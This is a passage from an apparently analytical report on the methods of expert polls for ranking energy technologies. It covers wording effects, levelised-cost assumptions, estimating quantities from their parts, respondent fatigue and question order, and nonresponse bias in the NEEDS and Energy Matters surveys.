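Many changes in wording have no effect on a ranking. If a harsher question adds 2 points to every option's score on one criterion, every total rises by the same amount and the order stays the same. The order can change if the question raises the scores of only some options. For example, if three options score 60, 50 and 40 and only the second gains 15 points, it takes the lead.

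Wording that multiplies every score on a criterion by the same number lies between these cases. It doesn't change the order on that criterion, but when the organiser adds up several criteria, it has the same effect as changing that criterion's weight. In the earlier example, technology X scores 9 for cost and 4 for safety, and technology Y scores 6 for both, so X wins by 13 to 12. If a different question added 2 points to both safety scores, X would still win, by 15 to 14. If it multiplied them by 1.6, Y would win by 15.6 to 15.4. Rescaling the scores on each criterion from worst to best, as NEEDS did, would remove both effects.

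The AI surveys contain examples of both kinds of wording. The fixed-years form produced later dates throughout the survey, so a list of milestones in which every item used the same mix of forms should keep roughly the same order. But Grace and colleagues also put tasks, occupations and overall human-level performance on one chart, and they warn in the caption that the three groups of questions had different formats that may have influenced the answers. It is fairly safe to compare tasks with each other on that chart, but not with occupations, because differences in the noun and the surrounding questions could account for decades of difference in the answers.

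When a scale has fixed ends, a change in wording can have less effect on scores that are already near the limit. In the Energy Matters poll, coal scored 9.8 out of 10 for carbon dioxide, natural gas 5.1 and wind 2.8. A question that stressed the dangers of climate change could have raised the scores of gas and wind by several points, but coal's by no more than 0.2. Coal's total would have improved relative to the others, even though the new wording would have been harsher on every technology that emits carbon dioxide.

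## Should experts judge the answer or calculate it?

Experts who read a question the same way can still use different methods to answer it. If a poll asks what electricity from wind costs, one expert may give an impression of how expensive wind power seems, and another may recall a figure from an industry report. A third may roughly estimate the price of the turbines and their output and divide one by the other, and a fourth may run a financial model. Unless the organiser asks for one of these methods, a poll will probably collect a mixture.

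Mearns and Sornette say NEEDS left open whether experts should judge the answer or calculate it, but this criticism applies better to their own Energy Matters poll, because NEEDS respondents did not supply the figures. Participants in the Energy Matters poll gave diesel generators a poor score for cost of energy. Mearns and Sornette suspect they were thinking of the high prices that backup generators can charge when electricity is scarce, rather than the cost of running them.

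Averaging reduces random error, but it does not help when experts have estimated different things. If some estimated costs and others estimated prices, the average is not an estimate of either.

### How experts who agree can report different costs

The usual measure of the cost of electricity is the levelised cost, which is what a plant must earn per unit of electricity to cover all its costs over its lifetime, including a return for investors. A simple version of the formula is:

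cost per kilowatt-hour = (capital cost × annual charge rate + fixed yearly cost) / (8,760 × capacity factor) + fuel cost per kilowatt-hour

The capital cost is the price of building the plant, per kilowatt of output. The annual charge rate is the share of that price the plant must earn each year to repay it with interest. A year has 8,760 hours, and the capacity factor is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year.

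Suppose a wind farm costs $1,500 per kilowatt to build and $40 per kilowatt a year to run, with a charge rate of 8 per cent and a capacity factor of 0.35. Its electricity costs (1,500 × 0.08 + 40) / (8,760 × 0.35) = $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, or $52 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours). An expert who assumes a windier site with a capacity factor of 0.45 will get $41. An expert who keeps the original site but assumes a charge rate of 6 per cent will get $42. Both answers are about a fifth lower than the first, even though all three use the same building and running costs.

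The charge rate depends mostly on interest. For an interest rate r and a plant that lasts n years, it is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Over 25 years, an interest rate of 6.2 per cent gives a charge rate of 8 per cent, and 3.4 per cent gives 6 per cent. Specialists in wind turbines have no special knowledge of future interest rates, but their cost estimates depend on those rates.

These assumptions can change a ranking because they affect some technologies more than others. The table compares the wind farm with an invented gas plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt to build and $20 a year to run, has a capacity factor of 0.55, and burns $30 of fuel per megawatt-hour.

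| Assumptions | Wind, $ per MWh | Gas, $ per MWh | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge rate 8% | 52 | 51 | Gas |
| Charge rate 6% | 42 | 47 | Wind |
| Charge rate 8%, windier site | 41 | 51 | Wind |

Low interest rates help wind power more than gas because nearly all of wind's costs come at the start. If some experts assume an interest rate of 8 per cent and the others 6 per cent, gas at the original site will have the lower average cost only if about three quarters or more of the panel assume 8 per cent. The result of a poll that appears to compare wind with gas would then depend on how many respondents assumed each rate.

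The figures that experts recall also depend on hidden assumptions. Mearns and Sornette found one source that put nuclear power's energy return on energy invested at 5 to 15 and another that put it at 75. The figure of 75 is based on a reactor running at 91 per cent of full output for 60 years. They calculate that it falls to 44 if the reactor runs at 80 per cent for 40 years. Two experts could each quote a published figure correctly and still differ by a factor of five or more.

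A levelised cost also leaves out the expense of backing up wind and solar power when the weather is unfavourable, which Mearns and Sornette asked their participants to include. An expert who recalls a levelised cost therefore answers a narrower question than one who follows that instruction, and the difference affects wind and solar power much more than coal or gas.

### When it helps to estimate the parts

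A step-by-step estimate relies on decomposition, which means estimating the parts of a quantity and combining them. The early experiments used general-knowledge questions whose answers were on record. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five such questions. One asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroid cameras, the number of packs per owner and the share that was colour film.

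The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer has an error ratio of 1. In one group, the median error ratio for the film question was 21.1 for direct answers and 2.1 for answers built from parts. Students who estimated the parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and only slightly. Estimating the parts helped most on the questions people knew least about. When asked how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64 per cent of those who answered directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of those who estimated the parts.

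Students who answered directly were free to break the problems down themselves, but few wrote calculations on their forms. In a small follow-up, 11 students who had to devise their own steps did somewhat worse than 11 who were given the steps, though the difference could have been due to chance. An organiser who wants step-by-step estimates should therefore supply the steps.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition*, using ten questions and 280 participants, that decomposition does not always help. They expected it to improve answers when people were unsure of a very large number, meaning one with at least seven digits. The table shows typical error ratios for seven of the ten questions.

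| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the United States, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of a TV listings magazine | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
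| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Estimating a number from its parts improved the answers to five of the six questions about large numbers, though only three of these improvements were clearly more than chance. It worsened the answers to three of the four questions about small numbers. The question about immigrants shows why. Participants disagreed about each part as widely as about the total, so breaking up the problem replaced one uncertain number with several.

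When experts' estimates are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If all six parts of the film question were 20 per cent too high, the errors in population and family size would cancel, because the calculation divides one by the other to get the number of families. The other four errors would still make the answer 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times the truth. When the errors are independent, some cancel, so two parts with typical errors of 20 per cent give a product with a typical error of about 29 per cent. MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

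Such errors are likely in a poll about power technologies, because someone who is optimistic about wind power will probably be optimistic about every part of its cost. In the example above, an expert who estimates capital and running costs 20 per cent too low and the capacity factor 20 per cent too high will get $35 per megawatt-hour instead of $52, which is a third too low.

The experiments support decomposing deaths per kilowatt-hour more strongly than decomposing cost. Few people have any feeling for a number like 0.000000000016, but they can estimate how often accidents happen, how many people die in one, and how much electricity a plant generates. The later chapter also recommends decomposition for unfamiliar units. An energy specialist already knows roughly what a megawatt-hour costs today, so a direct estimate may be just as accurate. However, the participants in these experiments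 were answering questions outside their expertise, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with specialists to learn when decomposition is more accurate for them.

Estimating the parts of a cost shows what the expert assumed, even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate. An organiser who receives only "$42" cannot tell whether the expert expects better wind or cheaper finance. With the parts, the organiser can also easily recalculate every expert's answer using the same interest rate.

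### Totals and parts in two surveys of wind experts

Two large surveys of wind specialists collected both direct estimates of cost and the inputs needed to calculate it. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports answers that 163 experts gave in 2015. They estimated the levelised cost of a typical project in 2020, 2030 and 2050, giving a middle estimate, a low one that they thought the actual cost had a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high one that they thought it had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. For 2014 and 2030 they also estimated five inputs: capital cost, running cost, capacity factor, project lifetime and the cost of finance.

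The researchers could work out why each expert expected costs to fall only because the survey asked for the parts of the cost, not just the total. They changed one part at a time from the expert's 2014 value to the 2030 value and recalculated the cost. For wind farms on land, the largest savings came from cheaper construction and higher capacity factors. For turbines fixed to the seabed, they came from cheaper construction and cheaper finance.

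The answers also depended on what the form supplied. It gave a default cost for 2014, which experts could replace with their own, and about 80 per cent kept it. When the team surveyed 140 experts in 2020, they required everyone to supply a starting figure, because the default might have influenced the forecasts in the first survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2020 results and compares the earlier forecasts with what had happened since.

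The earlier forecasts were much too cautious. In 2015 the median expert expected costs to fall by 24 to 30 per cent by 2030, depending on the type of wind power. By 2019 costs had already fallen by 28 to 36 per cent for onshore wind and by 28 to 49 per cent for offshore wind, more than even the low-cost forecasts had implied for that year.

Different assumptions explain only a little of the forecasting error. The researchers had told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and material prices, both of which then fell. Adjusting for these changes narrows the gap for onshore wind by only about 5 per cent of the cost. Because the instructions were explicit, the researchers could separate the effect of these assumptions from errors about the technology and the market. For example, the experts knew that turbine size would matter most, but they underestimated how fast it would increase.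 In five years, turbines grew by nearly half the amount the experts had expected over 16 years.

The surveys do not show whether estimating the parts made the experts more accurate, because the researchers asked everyone for both the overall answer and its parts. The more accurate experts had given wider ranges between their low and middle forecasts. Among those forecasting onshore wind, people with broad knowledge of the whole system did better than specialists in one component. A poll that asks only for one best guess would lose the information in those ranges.

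### Do quick scores match measured data?

Mearns and Sornette chose judgement over calculation because filling in 156 values from data would have been an enormous task, and some of the data do not exist. For example, they note that nobody knows how many roofers worldwide die each year installing solar panels. They compared the participants' average scores with published data where they could find any. The match was close for cost (R² = 0.90) and carbon dioxide (0.97, for five technologies), and weaker for deaths (0.71).

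A high R² across a few technologies can hide large errors. Suppose three technologies cost $50, $60 and $70 per megawatt-hour and three others cost $150, $160 and $170. Experts give them scores of 3, 2.5 and 2, and then 8, 7.5 and 7, where a low score means cheap. They have ranked each group in reverse order, but R² is still 0.90 because the gap between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. R² would also stay the same if the experts believed that everything cost twice as much as it does.

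The results also depend on which technologies are included. The figure of 0.97 for carbon dioxide leaves out wind, solar and biomass, whose merits are most in dispute and whose scores did not match the published data. The R² of 0.92 for energy return on energy invested leaves out nuclear power, whose published value of 75 did not fit on the chart.

The scores for deaths show a typical weakness of scoring by impression. Mearns and Sornette say that participants ranked the technologies roughly correctly but perhaps scored the safer ones too high. Coal scored 6.8 and wind 3.6. If 1 meant no deaths and equal steps on the scale meant equal numbers of deaths, wind would kill almost half as many people per unit of electricity as coal. Their three sources for coal gave 10, 25 and 60 deaths per terawatt-hour, so on the middle figure wind would kill about 11. MacGregor and Armstrong expected this kind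 of error, in which people replace an extreme number with a more ordinary one. The organiser could have avoided it by calculating these scores from published death rates, but someone would still have had to choose a source, because the figures for coal differ widely.

The close match for cost is puzzling because the scores and the published data should have measured different things. Participants were supposed to score costs in 2018, including backup for wind and solar power. Mearns and Sornette compared the scores with levelised costs published in 2014 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. By 2018 the cost of wind power had been falling steeply for four years.

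Participants may have remembered older figures and ignored the instruction about backup. Or they may have known how far costs had fallen and added enough for backup to make up the difference. If the cost of wind power had fallen by a third, they would have had to add half of the new cost for backup to reach the old level. The poll did not record how people arrived at their scores, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

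More recent data make the scores for wind and solar power harder to rely on. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), a summary from the American laboratory that led the wind surveys, put the average levelised cost of onshore wind power in the United States at $35 per megawatt-hour, with many sales agreements below $20. *Clean technology cost projections*, a collection of forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen, cites studies in which many projections were too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Neither source includes the cost of backup, so neither refutes a score that did. But a score that matched 2014 costs can match today's only if backup has become more expensive as wind and solar have become cheaper.

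Mearns and Sornette conclude that their scores could stand in for data that do not exist, such as figures for environmental costs and land footprint. The checks don't support this, because they used criteria with published data, where experts can recall an answer. For coal, the average scores on most criteria settled after about five participants, but the average for land footprint was still rising after 12, which may reflect the lack of published data.

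### Experts against cost models

Forecasting what a technology will cost is a harder test, because there is no published answer to remember. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts with those of two simple models for six energy technologies. The researchers started the models from various past years to forecast costs for 2019, then checked both sets of forecasts against the actual costs.

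One model was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount built doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a cost of $100 falls to $100 × 0.8³, or about $51, after three doublings (an eightfold increase). The other model was Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle forecasts were closer to it. Wider ranges could explain the first result but not the second. However, both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policies, markets and social pressure.

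The wind surveys seem to support the opposite conclusion. Wiser and colleagues argue that there is no reason to think expert surveys are less accurate than other methods for wind power. The cost of onshore wind power fell by 35 to 46 per cent for each doubling of capacity between 2014 and 2019, two to four times the long-term rate, so extending the old trend would have been as wrong as the experts were. For offshore wind, extending the trend would probably have predicted rising costs, while the experts correctly expected costs to start falling.

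These findings are compatible. Meng and colleagues' results are a better guide to which method is usually more accurate, because they cover six technologies, while the wind researchers were defending their own method on one. But Meng's team chose its models after the costs had fallen, whereas the experts made their forecasts beforehand. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the team also cautions that it studied one period and a set of related technologies. A single cause could therefore have driven several of the results.

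Calculation also leaves room for judgement. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that forecasts can differ substantially even with the same learning rate, depending on which technologies the forecaster assumes learn from one another. Suppose engineers have built 1 gigawatt of a new design and 15 gigawatts of older ones, and then build another 15 of the new design. The new design's total doubles four times, so if it learns only from itself, a learning rate of 20 per cent cuts a cost of $100 to $41. If all the designs learn together, the total rises from 16 to 31 gigawatts, just under one doubling, and the cost falls only to $81. The formula can't be used to decide which assumption is right, but an engineer who knows how much the designs have in common may have a good idea.

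Some researchers therefore ask experts for something other than the cost. As *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes, Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 how complex a technology's components were and how much they had to be customised for each site. They converted the ratings into learning rates using data on existing technologies. When they checked the method against the cost histories of wind, solar panels and solar thermal power, between 83 and 100 per cent of the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew those histories, and wide ranges are more likely to overlap. Forecasting a technology whose costs are still unknown would be a better test.

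Another approach is to ask experts about a single input. For *Regional impacts on decarbonisation under evolving financing conditions for energy technologies*, researchers surveyed people from central banks, other financial institutions, universities and policy bodies about future interest rates, and used the answers to design scenarios for energy system models. The respondents were judging something they knew about, without having to know how an interest rate affects the cost of a wind farm.

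### What to calculate and what to ask for

An organiser should calculate whatever follows from a formula and ask experts for the inputs that nobody can look up. In a poll about the cost of electricity in 2050, the organiser would ask engineers about capital costs and capacity factors, take interest rates from finance specialists or set one rate for all technologies, and then calculate the levelised cost. The organiser should also convert costs into scores, so that respondents estimate dollars and don't each have to decide whether $60 deserves a 4 or a 5.

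For each quantity, a small pilot can help the organiser decide whether to ask experts for the whole or its parts. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, the questions about large numbers were those where the upper quartile of direct guesses was more than ten times the lower quartile. If a pilot finds a similar spread, breaking the question down is probably worthwhile, provided that people know the parts better than the whole. If direct answers already agree closely, extra steps mostly add chances for error.

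The instructions should then say what to include and which method to use. For example:

> Estimate the cost of building an onshore wind farm in Germany in 2040, in 2025 euros per kilowatt. Leave out interest and backup costs, which we will add for every technology. Please give your own estimate without looking up a forecast.

The last sentence suits a poll that wants independent judgement. If the organiser wants experts to use the best available data instead, they should all get the same figures, with their date and assumptions. Sharing figures makes answers easier to compare, but it may also pull answers towards those figures, as the default in the 2015 wind survey may have done.

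Experts will not always follow the instructions, so the form should ask how they reached their answers. Four choices are enough: impression, recalled figure, rough estimate in steps, or calculation. Anyone who recalls a figure should give its source and year if they can. Asking this after each of the 156 scores in a poll like Energy Matters would double the number of answers, but asking once per criterion would add only 12.

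The organiser can then compute the ranking separately for each method. If the people who recalled published costs put wind power first and the people who relied on impressions put it eighth, a single average would hide the most important result. The comparison would not prove that the method caused the difference, since people who remember published figures may differ from the others in many ways, including knowledge. To isolate the method's effect, the organiser would have to assign the methods at random.

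## What do length and repetition do to the answers, and to who answers?

Asking experts to break down an estimate and explain how they reached it makes a poll more informative but longer. A longer poll can distort a ranking because tired respondents answer less carefully. It can also drive some people away, so the result reflects only those who remain.

### How many judgements each method needs

A poll that compares 8 options on 10 criteria needs 80 scores if respondents score every option directly on every criterion, plus a weight for each criterion. Under pairwise comparison, respondents say how much better one option is than another, for every pair of options on each criterion. Eight options form 28 pairs, so 10 criteria need 280 comparisons. Comparing the criteria with each other to set the weights adds 45, for a total of 325.

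The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei proposed in 2015, needs fewer comparisons. For each criterion, the respondent picks the best and worst options, then compares the best with all the others and all the others with the worst. Eight options take 13 comparisons per criterion (7 + 7 − 1, because the comparison of best with worst counts only once), so ten criteria take 130. Weighting the criteria in the same way adds 17, for a total of 147.

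| Size of poll | Direct scores (without weights) | Best-worst method | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 options, 10 criteria | 80 | 147 | 325 |
| 13 options, 12 criteria (as in Energy Matters) | 156 | 297 | 1,002 |
| 26 options, 36 criteria (as in NEEDS) | 936 | 1,833 | 12,330 |

At ten seconds per judgement, the poll in the first row would take 13, 25 or 54 minutes, depending on the method. Comparing all the pairs in the last row would take 34 hours. NEEDS respondents made none of these judgements because analysts had already filled in the values. Matrix sampling, which gives each respondent only part of the questionnaire, would also cut the time.

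Only 79 of the 325 pairwise comparisons are needed to determine all the scores and weights, and the rest check for contradictions. Respondents who answer every pair therefore spend about three quarters of their effort on checking, and fatigue may cause some of the contradictions.

The number of judgements is only a rough guide to the effort involved. Falconer and colleagues list "expert fatigue" as a bias and attribute it to both the amount and the complexity of the information experts must absorb. They suggest simplifying the task, splitting it into parts and explaining difficult quantities in plain language, but warn that a simplified task may no longer represent the real problem.

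### How tired respondents answer

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick set out the theory of satisficing in a 1991 paper, *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*. To answer carefully, a respondent has to work out what the question means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement, and fit that judgement to the answer format. People who satisfice may rush through all four steps, or skip the middle two and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is harder and when the respondent is less able or less motivated. Experts are able, but questions about 2050 are hard, and experts may lose motivation long before they have given a hundred scores.

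Organisers look for signs of satisficing, such as giving the same answer all the way down a grid, choosing a run of middle options, answering "don't know" many times, skipping questions, finishing very fast or quitting partway. No single sign proves that someone satisficed. For example, an expert who gives wind, nuclear and hydroelectric power the same score for carbon dioxide may believe that score is right for all three.

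Completion time is just as ambiguous. Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025), in *Has Anything Changed?*, polled scientists at Czech research institutions about the interpretation of quantum mechanics. They excluded every form completed in under eight minutes, an average of 48 seconds per question. This rule removes people who clicked at random, but it could also remove a specialist who made up their mind on these questions years ago.

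Satisficing can change a ranking even if nobody means to favour an option. Suppose respondents score two technologies out of 10. Technology A deserves 8 on an early criterion and 4 on a late one, and technology B deserves 5 and 8, so B should win by 13 to 12. If 40 per cent of respondents are tired when they reach the late criterion and give both technologies a 5, A's average there rises to 4.4 and B's falls to 6.8. A then wins by 12.4 to 11.8. These middle answers affect the ranking in the same way as cutting the late criterion's weight by 40 per cent.

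When respondents give the same answer down a whole grid, the harm depends on the layout. If each page covers one criterion and lists all the options, a respondent who gives every option a 5 adds nothing to the differences between them. But if each page covers one option and lists all the criteria, as in the Energy Matters poll, a respondent who gives one option all 4s and the next all 7s has entered a single overall impression many times. That respondent's totals appear to combine many criteria but reflect only that impression.

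### Experiments on length and position

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that vary whether a question appears early or late in the form. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and randomly ordered its blocks of questions. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished. Those who continued answered later questions faster, wrote shorter answers to open questions and gave more uniform answers in grids. Because the order was random, the content of the later questions cannot explain these changes.

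In a similar test of much longer surveys, Dahyeon Jeong and colleagues shuffled the order of questions in household interviews that lasted two to three hours (*Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, 2023). An additional hour raised the probability that a respondent would skip a question by between 10 and 64 per cent. It also lowered reported food spending by 25 per cent, because people left out more items. A poll that adds up scores would have a similar problem if it treated blanks as zeros, because criteria that came late in the poll would lose points as respondents tired.

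Length does not always do this much harm. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) compared 50-minute and 35-minute versions of the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of public attitudes, which people in Austria filled in themselves online or on paper. The shorter version had a slightly but significantly higher response rate, and the researchers found little other difference in who took part or how well they answered. But even the shorter version was long, so people who dislike long forms may have refused both.

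Whether a survey's length lowers its response rate seems to depend on whether people know the length beforehand. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, notes that several studies of web surveys found no link between length and participation when the invitation did not mention length. Studies that announced a longer time did find lower response. An unannounced length can't stop people from starting, but it can make them give up later. Revilla and Hoehne (2020), in a research note on online surveys, cite a study in which longer surveys had more "don't know" answers and more people who broke off.

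Question order can also affect answers in polls too short to tire people. Bendtsen (2023), in *The effect of question order on outcomes in the core outcome set*, randomised the order of four groups of questions for 7,334 people who had looked online for help with their drinking. People who first answered questions about their recent drinking and its effects reported drinking more on average. The form took a median of only 4 minutes and 16 seconds, so fatigue is an unlikely cause, and early questions probably changed how people thought about later ones. In a long poll, a difference between early and late answers may therefore reflect both fatigue and the influence of earlier questions.

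Most of these experiments tested members of the general public, and they varied the questionnaire's length or a question's position, not how repetitive the questions were. An expert poll may ask for the same kind of score 130 times, which could be much more tedious than a social survey of equal length that covers politics, health and family life. But experts may also care more about the subject and so tolerate more questions.

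### What happens with experts

The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers often use Delphi polls to agree on a core outcome set, the minimum list of results that every trial of a treatment should measure. Participants rate a list of possible outcomes, such as survival or pain, then rate them again after seeing how others answered. In *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019) analysed 31 of these projects, in which clinicians, patients and researchers rated between 8 and 148 items. Second-round response rates were 1.4 percentage points lower for each additional 10 items.

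Going from 20 items to 100 would lower the response rate by about 11 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2 to 20. Rates varied far more than this between individual polls. One with 9 items kept 52 per cent of its participants, while one with 148 kept 86 per cent. Larger panels also had lower response rates, possibly because organisers contacted members of small panels personally.

This study is observational, and projects with long lists may have differed in other ways, such as how they recruited people. Barrington, Young and Williamson (2021), in *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, found signs that response rates were higher when projects recruited patients through treatment centres. But Gargon and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of length, because they counted only people invited to the second round. Most of these had completed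 the first round, so anyone put off by the sight of a long list had already dropped out.

Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, ran a stronger test, a randomised trial within a Delphi poll on surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. Patients and health professionals rated how essential 68 outcomes were on a scale from 1 to 9. Half received a form that began with the 38 outcomes that patients report themselves, such as quality of life, and the rest received the same form with the 30 clinical outcomes first.

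Among professionals, 83 per cent returned the form that began with patients' outcomes, and 52 per cent returned the one that began with clinical outcomes. A reminder sent only to the second group raised its figure to 65 per cent. The two forms had the same length and the same questions, yet the gap was as large as Gargon and colleagues' estimate would predict from more than 200 extra items. Brookes and colleagues suggest that surgeons who first saw the patients' outcomes wanted to say that other things mattered more. That explanation is a guess, but the experiment shows that the opening of a form can affect which experts answer it.

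The order also seemed to change which outcomes reached the next round. Among professionals, 20 of the 68 outcomes (29 per cent) passed the threshold under one order but not the other, though this probably overstates the effect of order. An outcome passed if at least 70 per cent of the group rated it 7 or higher. If exactly 70 per cent of all surgeons would rate an outcome that high, each group has roughly an even chance of passing it, so two groups would often disagree even with identical forms. The trial had no two groups with the same order, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance. The groups also differed in who had replied.

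The evidence that order changed the ratings themselves is stronger for patients than for professionals. A typical patient rated 66 per cent of patients' outcomes essential when those outcomes came first, and 90 per cent when they followed the clinical outcomes. The corresponding test among professionals found no clear effect. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, mentions an argument that order should matter little on written forms because people have longer to think. In this trial, order mattered for patients even though they filled in paper forms at home.

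Jedlička and colleagues' poll of scientists shows how hard it is to identify fatigue without an experiment. They cut an earlier questionnaire from 16 questions to 10 to limit its length, and let people skip questions. Of 40 respondents, 38 answered the first question, 39 the second and only 30 the seventh. Fatigue could explain the drop, but a missing answer option is at least as good an explanation. The seventh question asked which interpretation of quantum mechanics respondents preferred, and had no option for having no preference. In an earlier poll of 149 physicists, 36 per cent had none.

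The Energy Matters poll asked for 12 scores per technology and spread the technologies over more than three weeks, so each sitting was short. Participants still distinguished between technologies late in the series. Geothermal power, eleventh in the schedule, scored 44.9, while tidal lagoons, just before it, scored 74.2. But everyone scored coal first, so coal may have become the standard for judging the other technologies. Mearns and Sornette could have checked this by varying the order between participants.

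### The NEEDS participation record

NEEDS kept better records of participation than many polls. In Survey II, which tested the draft list of 40 indicators, Burgherr and colleagues invited 2,848 people. Of these, 660 visited the website and 275 finished the survey, a response rate of 9.7 per cent.

The form had 60 questions, but 40 of them asked for at least two judgements about an indicator, so a respondent had to give about 100 answers.

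Another 385 people left partly completed forms, most of which contained very little information. Only 24 had filled in most of the form up to question 23, and two more had completed most of the whole form. So the great majority gave up near the start, before they could have tired of repeated questions. They may have seen how long or difficult the form was, or just been curious. Of the roughly 300 people who got well into the form, nine in ten finished it.

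Some respondents who finished the form left questions unanswered. One energy specialist wrote that it was far too long and wordy, and monotonous and laborious to fill in, and skipped the last questions because they seemed to lead through another loop on the same subject. Others wrote that they had stopped somewhere or had lacked the time for some questions. Another said that 40 indicators were too many to keep in view, and therefore to judge sensibly and consistently. Of those who finished, 44 per cent thought the list too long, and the 96 people who proposed a smaller number suggested 22 on average.

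The length of the list also affected respondents' judgements of individual indicators. Burgherr and colleagues conclude that people rejected indicators mainly to shorten the list, not because they considered them irrelevant. One respondent marked many as "do not keep" after reading that the final list might not include them all, and hesitated to choose "very high" in case something more important came later. Another found it hard to decide what to keep without knowing how many criteria were still to come.

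These habits would penalise some indicators more than others if they grew stronger through the form. Environmental indicators came first, then economic, then social. More than a quarter of respondents wanted to drop 1 of the 11 environmental indicators, 5 of the 9 economic ones and 8 of the 20 social ones. Everyone saw the same order, so we cannot separate the effect of position from opinions about the content. People may have cared more about the environment, and the rejection rate did not rise steadily through the form. The project acted on these answers by removing the indicator that most people wanted to drop, work quality, which was in the social section.

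Survey III, which asked for weights, had a lower response rate. Schenler and colleagues report that 159 of the 3,168 people invited (5.0 per cent) gave weights. Mearns and Sornette write that only 159 of 2,848 invited experts took part, but this combines the Survey III respondents with the number invited to Survey II. The error changes the percentage only slightly, from 5.0 to 5.6, but it conflates two surveys with different tasks.

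The Survey III site was demanding. Respondents filled in a short form about their background, then had to register on a second website and wait for a password by email. Of the 259 people who completed the background form, only 117 are known to have gone on to give weights. Another 42 gave weights without a matching background form. Mearns and Sornette suggest that the time needed to answer 936 questions may explain the low response, but respondents did not face that many questions.

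The second stage lost 142 people. If all of them had continued, 301 people would have given weights, or 9.5 per cent of those invited, which is close to the rate for Survey II. The burden of the second website may have cut participation by about half. It cannot explain why nine in ten of those invited completed neither part, unless they expected a burden before seeing it. Some may have, because the invitation list came largely from Survey II. The Energy Matters poll had no complicated website, yet it drew only about one participant for every ten regular commenters on its blog.

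### When a low response rate biases the result

A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. Nonresponse bias arises only if those who answer differ from those who do not. Its size is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

The formula holds because the mean for everyone invited is the average of the respondents' and non-respondents' means, weighted by group size. Suppose 5 per cent of those invited respond and give the environment an average weight of 48 per cent, while the others would have given it 40 per cent. The bias is then 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 percentage points. If the others would also have given it 48 per cent, the bias is zero.

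Raising the response rate can increase the bias if the new respondents are unusual. If a shorter form raises response from 10 to 30 per cent, but the gap between respondents' and non-respondents' means widens from 2 points to 5, the bias grows from 1.8 points to 3.5. This could happen if the shorter form mostly attracted people with strong opinions.

Organisers know the response rate but not what non-respondents would have said. They can still compare the kinds of people who answered with the kinds they invited. For NEEDS, the main concern is the large share of academics among respondents. Mearns and Sornette think academics were more likely to respond because they have more free time and feel better equipped for difficult questions, which would mean that the burden of the survey affected who answered.

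The invitation list explains only part of the imbalance. Academics and consultants made up about 40 per cent of the people invited to Survey III. If every group had responded at the same rate, they would have been about 48 of the 120 respondents whose group is known. They were 94, or 78 per cent, which means that they responded at more than five times the rate of everyone else.

A higher response rate among academics does not show that burden was the cause, because they may have been more interested in the subject or have known the researchers who invited them. One way to separate these explanations is to check whether the academic share grew as the task became harder. In Survey II, academics made up 61.5 per cent of respondents and consultants between 5 and 10 per cent, for a combined share of between 66 and 72 per cent. The combined share rose to 78 per cent in the more demanding Survey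 III. This fits the burden explanation, but the rise is small, and the group of 39 Survey III respondents is unknown.

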